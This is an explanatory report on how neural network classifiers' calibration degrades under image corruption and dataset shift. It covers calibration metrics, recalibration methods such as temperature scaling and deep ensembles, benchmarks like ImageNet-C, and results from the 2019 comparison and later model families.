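# How Neural Network Calibration Degrades Under Corruption and Dataset Shift

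## Calibration, dataset shift and how the two are measured together

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each class, and users often treat the largest one as the chance that the prediction is correct. This is justified only if the network is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 should be correct.

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Blur, fog, a new camera or a new hospital can all cause it. Shift usually lowers accuracy, and its effect on calibration depends on whether confidence falls too. Suppose accuracy drops from 90 to 60 per cent. An equal drop in average confidence would warn the user, but confidence that stayed near 90 per cent would hide the loss of accuracy. Researchers measure this gap between accuracy and confidence, look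 for its causes, and compare methods that might reduce it.

### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.98 without changing the prediction. Confidence therefore depends on the logits' size as well as their order, and training can increase their size without changing any predictions.

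Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true one and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. The probability on the left runs over some population of images and labels, and much of what follows hangs on that detail. Calibration is a relation between a network and a population of data. The same weights can satisfy the condition on one population and miss it badly on another.

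A finite sample cannot show exactly whether a network is calibrated, because confidence is continuous and few predictions share the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins, such as those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated network follows the diagonal, and bins below the diagonal are overconfident. *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey by Wang (2023), gives the opposite reading, which is correct only if the axes are swapped. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a handful of images.

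### What the measures capture and what they miss

The most common summary of such a diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the number of predictions in all, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. Because of the absolute value, ECE does not distinguish a network that is too sure from one that is too hesitant. The signed gap does:

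$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) expresses ECE through the residual of each prediction, which is 1 if the prediction is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the confidence. ECE averages the residuals within each bin and drops the signs before combining the bins, while the signed gap is the average of all residuals with the sign reversed. The size of the signed gap therefore never exceeds ECE, and the two are equal in size when every bin errs in the same direction. When bins err in opposite directions, their errors offset each other in the signed gap, which can be misleading on its own. For example, if half the predictions have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8,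 and the other half have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.7, the signed gap is 0 and ECE is 0.1.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions over three classes, using five equal bins. With ten bins the ECE is 0.176, or 0.236 if the prediction with a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above that boundary instead of the one below. Part of the rise is an artefact, because a bin with a single prediction has an accuracy of either 0 or 1 and so shows a gap however good the network is. Wide bins introduce error too, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves, for its own version of the measure, that binning never overstates the true error when data are unlimited, and that with limited data each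 added bin leaves less data per bin. A better estimator does not fully solve the problem, since according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared form of the error has a finite-sample guarantee without assumptions about the data.

The number of bins matters more in some cases than in others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports relative differences of up to about 13 per cent between 10 and 20 bins for a language model whose stated confidences cluster on two or three values, which is close to the worst case for binning. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies networks that classify every pixel of an image, recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and found the same ranking of methods each time. So a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two papers probably means little, but binning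 is unlikely to explain a rise from 2 to 20 per cent under corruption.

A more basic weakness is that a useless model can have an ECE of zero. Pavlovic gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 for every picture. The model is perfectly calibrated because it is right 70 per cent of the time, but its confidence carries no information about any particular picture.

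Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tested this in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They ran a widely downloaded vision transformer (a type of image network) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced every confidence with the network's average accuracy on held-out images. Accuracy stayed at 85.14 per cent, while ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18 per cent, far below the 2.59 per cent that temperature scaling achieved. A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would therefore have made this replacement look like the best method. A low ECE is thus weak evidence in a model's favour, but a very high one still counts against it, as *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on recalibrating ensembles, concedes while criticising the measure.

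ECE is also limited because it uses only the probability of the top class. Suppose two networks both give 0.6 to "no creature" on the road ahead, but one gives the remaining 0.4 to "animal" and the other gives it to "person". ECE treats these predictions the same, although a self-driving car should treat them differently. Class-wise ECE, one of several variants in Wang's survey, bins the probabilities of each class separately to capture such differences.

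The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) need no bins and use more than the question of right or wrong:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

In the Brier score, $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In NLL, $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability of the true class. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score only by outputting the true class probabilities, and it cannot do so with a constant forecast. In the vision transformer experiment, NLL rose from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275, so either would have been enough to detect the trick. Chidambaram and Ge therefore ask researchers to report one of them alongside ECE.

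The Brier score and NLL weight errors differently. If the probability of the true class drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the Brier score hardly changes, while NLL for that image doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. A few confident mistakes can dominate NLL, and a single probability of zero for a true class makes it infinite, which happened to two of the recalibration methods in the same experiment. The scale of a Brier score is also worth checking, because *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) divides it by the number of classes, which makes it 1,000 times smaller on ImageNet.

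Both scores measure calibration together with other properties of the predictions. The Brier score, for instance, splits into one part for miscalibration and another for how well the model separates easy cases from hard ones. A rise in the score on blurred images may come from either part.

### Overconfident networks and the methods meant to correct them

The modern literature starts with Guo and colleagues in 2017. Work from 2005 had found that small neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its ECE, measured with 15 bins, was 16.53 per cent, compared with 4.85 per cent for LeNet. On most of the other image and text datasets they tried,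 ECE was between 4 and 10 per cent.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that calibration got worse as networks were made deeper or wider, given batch normalisation (a step that rescales the activations inside the network), or trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. The paper does not claim to prove cause, but its training curves suggest a mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident in those predictions. Late in training, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test images rose again, while the test error still fell from 29 to 27 per cent.

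Temperature scaling is a simple fix for this miscalibration. It divides all logits by one number $T$, which the researcher picks to minimise NLL on held-out labelled data. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities (with $T = 2$, the confidence of 0.844 in the earlier example becomes 0.629) but keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48 to 1.86 per cent. A far more flexible correction, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix, overfitted the held-out data and raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.49 per cent.

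These figures rest on Guo and colleagues' stated assumption that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, at the fitted temperature $T$, the average loss expected from the model's own probabilities equals its actual loss on the held-out set. If the images then change and the actual loss rises, nothing in the procedure restores that equality.

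The main alternatives average over several sets of weights instead of rescaling a single output.

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts. When the networks disagree about an image, the average is flatter than their individual outputs, so confidence drops.

Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units on each pass, at test time as well as in training, so one network produces many predictions for the same input. The average of these predictions is the final prediction, and their spread roughly indicates the uncertainty about the network's weights.

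A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and it averages predictions over that distribution. Computing the exact distribution is infeasible for a large network, so practical versions approximate it. The Laplace approximation, for example, uses a Gaussian centred on the trained weights.

### Corrupted images, natural shift and inputs from no known class

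The easiest shift to study is one that researchers create themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet test images at five severities each. These corruptions don't change what an image depicts, so the original labels remain valid and all the measures described earlier still apply. The same photographs are used at each severity, so a change in score can't be due to a change in subject matter. However, heavy fog may hide the labeled object, so the original label is not always a fair target.

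Natural shift arises in real-world data instead of being generated by an algorithm. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes two forms. A model may meet domains absent from its training data, such as a new hospital or an unfamiliar wildlife camera, or it may meet familiar groups in new proportions. The data are still labelled, so accuracy and ECE can be computed, but several things tend to change at once. In four of the eight datasets in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), class frequencies change along with something else, such as the scanner or patient population. If calibration fails on these four, it is hard to tell which change caused the failure.

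Results on artificial corruptions may not carry over to natural shift. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand corrupted images but fail on new datasets, and a method that helped on a standard image set but consistently hurt on satellite images. Their own collection is biased toward harmful shifts, because they included only those that cause a substantial drop in performance and left out others that turned out to be harmless. It is therefore useful for studying how models fail, but poorly suited to estimating how often a change of site does any damage.

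Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained on, as when a network trained to classify ten kinds of animals and vehicles receives photographs of house numbers. Every class it can predict is wrong, so accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and NLL are undefined. Researchers can instead report the distribution of confidence, or of entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. They hope for low confidence and high entropy. Many papers, *WILDS* among them, also use "out-of-distribution" for images of the training classes that come from a new hospital or camera. On such images a confident answer may well be correct, and a method that lowered confidence on all of them could make calibration worse.

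### The standard test, with a worked example

Studies of calibration under shift, including the 2019 comparison of methods by Ovadia and colleagues, mostly follow the same procedure. Researchers train a network on in-distribution data and fit any recalibration, such as the temperature, on a held-out part of those data. They then fix both the network and the recalibration and test the model on a clean test set and a shifted one, using the shifted set's labels only to compute the scores.

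The freeze matters because it matches the conditions under which a model is deployed. A hospital that installs a scanner does not have thousands of labelled scans from it on the first day. Fitting $T$ on the shifted images instead measures how well a model can recover once labels are available. Tuning other settings to the shift can break the rule less visibly, so Roschewitz and colleagues fixed the strength of their training-time regularisers across all eight datasets, reasoning that nobody could tune it to a shift that has not happened yet. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions and ask anyone who does so to declare it.

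In an invented example of the test, a network outputs only three levels of confidence across 1,000 images, and each level forms its own bin.

| Confidence | Clean images | Right | Accuracy | Corrupted images | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 665 | 0.95 | 500 | 375 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 |

On the clean images, accuracy equals confidence in every row, so ECE is 0. Overall accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.865. The model needs no recalibration, so the second half of the test uses it unchanged.

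After corruption 585 answers are right and accuracy is 0.585. Mean confidence is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.80$. The gaps in the three rows are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20, which gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.215$$

The signed gap is also 0.215, because confidence exceeds accuracy in every row. Under corruption, 200 images left the top row and average confidence fell by 0.065, but accuracy fell by 0.28. For someone who acts only on predictions at 0.95 confidence, the error rate rose from one in twenty to one in four.

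A simplified Brier score, which compares each confidence with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, rises from 0.096 to 0.258, mostly because the corrupted images are harder to classify. If the network had given confidences of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.30 to the three groups of corrupted images, its ECE would be 0, but this score would still be 0.211. Miscalibration accounts for the remaining 0.047. That is enough to outweigh the benefit of varying the confidence between groups, since a constant confidence of 0.585 on every corrupted image would score 0.243, slightly better than the network. However, choosing that constant would require knowing the accuracy on the corrupted images beforehand.

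## Corrupted-image benchmarks and the 2019 comparison of methods

The standard test requires shifted images that every research group can use. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released two such sets, ImageNet-C and the smaller CIFAR-10-C, which they designed to measure accuracy. Later that year Ovadia and colleagues used both sets to compare the calibration of seven methods, and other studies have since reused their procedure and baselines.

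### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The 15 corruptions fall into four families. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply one extra corruption per family, so that researchers can tune a method without using the 15 that are scored.

| Family | Types in the benchmark | Spare type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
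| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Many of the corruption types imitate familiar image faults. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can result from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. Frost imitates ice crystals on a lens.

A program applies each of the 15 corruption types at five severities to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set. This gives 75 corrupted copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the program varies the effect from image to image. For example, each photograph gets a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich store the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so images with other corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, also have slight compression damage.

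CIFAR-10-C does the same to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Papers don't always use the same corruptions, so their averages can differ even for the same network. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, while *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) averages over all 19.

The severity levels are not a common unit either. Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so severity 3 of one type may be much harder than severity 3 of the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a network's errors on corruption $c$ by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

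$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. Averaged over the 15 types, a 50-layer ResNet scored 76.7 per cent, but nearly all of its advantage over AlexNet on corrupted images came from being better on clean ones, where its error rate was 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5. A second version of the score counts only the errors that corruption adds, and on this version the ResNet scored 105 per cent, slightly worse than AlexNet.

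Some ImageNet-C images at severity 5, the top of the scale, are barely recognisable. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, leaves out this level because the corruption often obscures the object. Obscured objects are a bigger problem for accuracy than for calibration, because a network that cannot identify an object can still lower its confidence.

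The benchmark's rules require a network to handle each image on its own, without adapting to a batch of images with the same corruption. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) argues that this is too restrictive for many applications, where plenty of unlabelled images with similar corruption are available. The 2019 calibration results all come from networks that did not adapt to such images.

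### Seven methods on 80 corrupted sets

Ovadia and colleagues wanted to know whether good calibration on familiar data carries over to shifted data, and whether any method's confidence falls at the same rate as its accuracy. They compared a plain network against temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and three methods that approximate a Bayesian neural network. One of these three, stochastic variational inference, learns the distribution over the weights during training, typically as a mean and a spread for each weight. It requires a lot of computation and is hard to train, so the study also included two versions that need less computation because they apply variational inference or dropout only to the last layer.

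The researchers trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The 16 corruption types at five severities gave 80 shifted test sets for each dataset. For dropout and the variational methods, they averaged 128 predictions per image. They tuned each method's settings on CIFAR-10 to maximise the likelihood of held-out clean data, but did not do this for ImageNet.

The table gives the median and 75th-percentile ECE across the 80 sets.

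| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
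| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the plain network's confidence was off by an average of about 29 percentage points or more. Temperature scaling reduced the median error by over 60 per cent but the 75th-percentile error by less than 40 per cent. On ImageNet, it reduced the 75th-percentile error by only about a fifth, while the ensemble reduced it by two thirds. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that fitting a temperature on clean validation images does not guarantee calibration under shift. The ensemble probably did better because its members' predictions can differ more on a badly damaged image than on a clear one, whereas temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every image.

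Other methods sometimes had lower ECE than the ensemble. Dropout was slightly better at the CIFAR-10 median. At the 25th percentile, where corruption does the least harm, dropout scored 0.021 and temperature scaling 0.022, both better than the ensemble's 0.031. Dropout also led at the 25th percentile on ImageNet, with 0.017 against 0.022. The ensemble's advantage is on the worst-affected sets, so a comparison on mildly corrupted images could easily have failed to show it.

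ECE also makes dropout look better on ImageNet than it was. Its median of 0.043 is less than half the plain network's 0.102, but its median Brier score was worse (0.754 against 0.733), and so was its negative log-likelihood (3.046 against 2.912). Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but its probabilities were less useful overall. The ensemble, by contrast, had the best median on all three measures, with a Brier score of 0.667 and a negative log-likelihood of 2.446. On CIFAR-10 it also had the best median Brier score, 0.299, followed by dropout at 0.349, variational inference at 0.363, temperature scaling at 0.392 and the plain network at 0.425. This is stronger evidence for ensembles than the ECE figures, since the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. (The paper's tables evidently leave out the division by the number of classes, because no ImageNet score could otherwise exceed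 0.002.)

The last-layer methods brought little or no gain. On CIFAR-10, both had about the same ECE as the plain network. On ImageNet, last-layer variational inference had a worse median Brier score than the plain network (0.766 against 0.733). The results for last-layer dropout are less clear. According to the paper's text, both last-layer methods performed worse than the plain network on shifted data, but the appendix shows last-layer dropout matching temperature scaling on ImageNet ECE and slightly beating the plain network on Brier score.

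Full variational inference did well on strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At the 75th percentile its Brier score of 0.604 was second only to the ensemble's 0.572. To make it work, the researchers had to remove batch normalisation, use a different activation function and apply variational inference to only one layer in each residual branch, so some of the difference from the other methods may come from the architecture. They found it difficult to get the method working on ImageNet, so the table has no ImageNet figures for it.

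### Whether the ensemble wins by size

Ovadia and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test whether an ensemble of ten networks does better simply because it has ten times as many weights as one network. They doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. This control is good but not exact, because doubling the filters doubles both the inputs and outputs of a convolutional layer, which only roughly quadruples its weights. Still, if size were the cause, a fourfold increase should have produced at least part of the gain.

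The researchers also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that about five gave most of the benefit, so ten members were more than necessary. Dropout and variational inference likewise improved little beyond five samples, though the main experiments used 128.

The methods also differ in how much computation and storage they need. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much of both as a single network, in training and in use. Dropout needs repeated passes but stores only one network, and variational inference stores two numbers per weight. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation or storage, which helps explain why people still use it despite its weaker results under shift.

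The main image results do not seem to depend on one laboratory's code. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 protocol with an 18-layer ResNet, 75 passes through the training data instead of 200, and four ensemble members or dropout samples. Its reported results for the plain network, dropout and the ensemble closely match those of 2019, on clean images and at severity 5. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020) used the same 80 sets and took its baselines from the 2019 study. Through this kind of reuse, many of the 2019 numbers became a reference for new methods. Later tests with other networks and more recent Bayesian methods have made the ranking less clear.

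### Digits, newsgroups, advertisements and bacteria

The study's first and simplest test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the small LeNet network. Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits by increasing angles or shifted them sideways. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all methods, but their Brier scores diverged. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the original test images but the best Brier score by a clear margin once the shift was large. It was less confident in general, and its high-confidence predictions were more often right. Temperature scaling did worse under shift than every method except the plain network.

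The MNIST results alone would have supported using variational inference. But the order of the methods changed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that rankings on MNIST do not reflect those on other datasets. Their warning is useful when reading calibration papers that test a new method only on digits.

The ranking of methods changed again on images of classes that were absent from training. When the CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy, although it had done worse than ensembles on strongly corrupted images. A method's calibration on corrupted images of familiar classes is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle images of new classes.

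For text, the researchers trained a small recurrent network to sort messages from ten of the 20 groups in a newsgroup collection. It classified 95.5 per cent of test messages correctly. They used messages from the other ten groups as "shifted" data and sentences from a separate corpus as fully out-of-distribution data. Both are out-of-distribution by this report's definitions, so ECE is undefined on them. The researchers therefore mixed them with ordinary test messages and measured accuracy among the predictions above each confidence threshold, counting any prediction on out-of-distribution data as an error.

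Ensembles did best by a wide margin. They were the only method whose entropy was consistently higher on messages from the unfamiliar groups, so a confidence threshold filtered out more of them. Temperature scaling barely raised the uncertainty on those messages. Both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network and made more confident mistakes, especially on the separate corpus.

The advertising test is the main exception to the pattern. It uses the Criteo dataset, which contains 37 million records of online advertisements, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. The task is to predict clicks, which make up about a quarter of the examples. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing each categorical value with a random one at a chosen probability, which roughly imitates how categories appear and disappear over time.

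| Method on Criteo | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | Brier score, median | Negative log-likelihood, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.385 | 0.788 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.391 | 0.829 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.373 | 0.577 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.366 | 0.552 |

On the shifted data, temperature scaling was worse than no correction on every measure in the table, although it suited the original data. On the corrupted images it had still helped, but less as the damage increased.

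The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its ECE was no better than the plain network's. To see why, Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty depends only on how often each label occurs. Resolution measures how far predictions separate likely clicks from unlikely ones, and reliability measures miscalibration, so lower reliability values are better. As the shift grew, the ensemble lost resolution faster than any other method but kept better reliability over most of the range. Reliability and ECE both measure calibration but rank the ensemble differently here, possibly because only reliability squares each error, which favours a method with fewer large errors. The large gap in negative log-likelihood between the ensemble and the plain network fits this explanation. Dropout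 had the best ECE on this task, and its Brier score became better than the ensemble's once the researchers had randomised more than about 60 per cent of the categorical values.

Variational inference failed on Criteo. Its ECE was 0.254 and its Brier score 0.512 at all three quartiles, so the amount of shift made no difference. A model that assigned every advertisement a near-zero probability of a click would score almost exactly the same, because about one in four examples is a click.

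The last task was to classify bacteria from short stretches of DNA. The network was trained on ten classes and tested on a mixture of those and 60 unknown ones. On the known classes alone, it was right about 80 per cent of the time. Ensembles were again well ahead, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. But even for the ensemble, fewer than 65 per cent of predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct. Although this figure depends on how many unknown bacteria the mixture contains, a simple confidence threshold was far from safe on this problem, even with the best method in the study.

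Ovadia and colleagues report that the order of the methods is mostly consistent, except on MNIST, and that ensembles are the most robust on most measures. This holds for the Brier score and for the tests with unknown classes, but by ECE alone, Criteo is a second exception.

### What artificial corruptions cannot show

The scores above describe networks from 2019 that were trained on clean photographs from a single dataset, so noisy and blurred images were unlike their training data. This is less true of models trained on billions of images from the web, and not all later networks show the same rise in calibration error.

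Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a large web collection, and easily found images resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C. On a standard measure of distance between image features, ImageNet-C was about 40 units from LAION, while their own set of six deliberately strange distortions, such as mosaics and overlaid geometric shapes, was about 70 units away. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show that a model has seen blurred pictures before rather than that it can cope with unfamiliar ones. They measured accuracy, but the same doubt applies to calibration, because a model that remains calibrated on ImageNet-C may not have been tested on much of a shift.

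Even networks trained on small datasets can encounter images resembling the test corruptions through data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) examined this effect in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur, and networks trained this way did better on motion blur without ever having seen it. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and measured how close each combination came to each corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, closeness predicted error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6. When they designed new corruptions that looked unlike the old ones, the augmentation methods with the best reputations lost much of their advantage, although some still helped.

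The 15 types also leave gaps. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) identifies two simple corruptions that do not overlap with anything in ImageNet-C, one affecting the border of the image and one obstructing part of it. A network can be robust to all 15 types without being robust to either of these.

How the benchmark weights its corruptions matters as well. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions as often as they occur in the real world:

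$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\bigl[P_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl(f(c(x)) = y\bigr)\bigr]$$

In this expression, $f$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean images, and $c$ is a corruption drawn from the real-world mixture $C$. The benchmark weights every corruption type and severity equally because nobody knows the true mixture, which would differ between settings such as a factory and a ski slope. A median ECE of 0.127 over 80 sets is therefore a fair basis for comparing two methods, but it does not predict the calibration error on images from any particular camera.

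*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) supports the earlier warning that results on artificial corruptions may not carry over to natural shift. The study tested 204 ImageNet models and calculated how far each model's accuracy under shift exceeded the level predicted from its clean accuracy. Among models with special robustness training or extra data, this excess on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with the excess on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Averaging over many corruptions may be part of the problem, because some individual types, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were more predictive than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that carefully chosen selections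 of corruptions predict natural robustness better than the existing benchmarks do. Both studies concern accuracy, so they do not settle whether calibration carries over any better.

Training that improves accuracy on artificial corruptions can lower it on images from a real camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them under different lighting and camera settings. Adding strong digital augmentation to a ResNet's training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7 to 57.4 per cent but lowered it on the photographs from 50.4 to 49.1 per cent. The drop is small, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographs of a screen are only partly realistic. The same network trained with both strong augmentation and a larger training set did much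 better on the photographs than the plain version, though the extra data may explain that.

Corrupting a fixed test set changes the images but not the share of each class, whereas natural shift often changes both. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, which uses CIFAR-10-C, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) accordingly restrict their conclusions to controlled changes of the image, with the task and classes held constant, and make no claim about dataset shift in general.

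## How calibration under shift differs between generations of networks

The ResNets in the 2019 comparison became worse calibrated as corruption got stronger. Later networks often have other architectures, and most are pretrained on a very large collection of images, then fine-tuned for a particular task. Calibration error still rises under corruption in many of these networks, though more slowly than in the ResNets. In some it falls, because they are underconfident on clean images and corruption partly offsets this.

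### Seven model families in 2021

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested whether earlier warnings about overconfidence applied to the best image classifiers of the time. The released measurements cover 180 models from 16 families, and the main comparison covers seven of those families.

| Family | Architecture | Training data besides ImageNet |
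|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | early convolutional network | none |
| BiT | ResNet | large labelled collections |
| ResNeXt-WSL | convolutional, related to ResNet | social media images with hashtags as labels |
| SimCLR | ResNet | none, but pretraining ignores the labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or Vision Transformer | images paired with text |
| ViT | Vision Transformer | large labelled collections |
| MLP-Mixer | fully connected layers only | large labelled collections |

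A convolutional network scans an image with small local filters. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. CLIP differs from the others in how it was trained. It learned to match images with text, so it can classify ImageNet photographs given only the class names, without fine-tuning.

On clean ImageNet images, MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks that Guo and colleagues measured in 2017. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy. So the trend found in 2017, that newer and more accurate networks were worse calibrated, did not last.

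On ImageNet-C, classification error and ECE generally both rose with corruption severity, as in 2019. But ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues judge that ECE rises so slowly in some recent families that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

They also tested three natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of the classes) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them). The order of the families was largely the same as on clean images. Models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet usually kept that position on the shifted sets.

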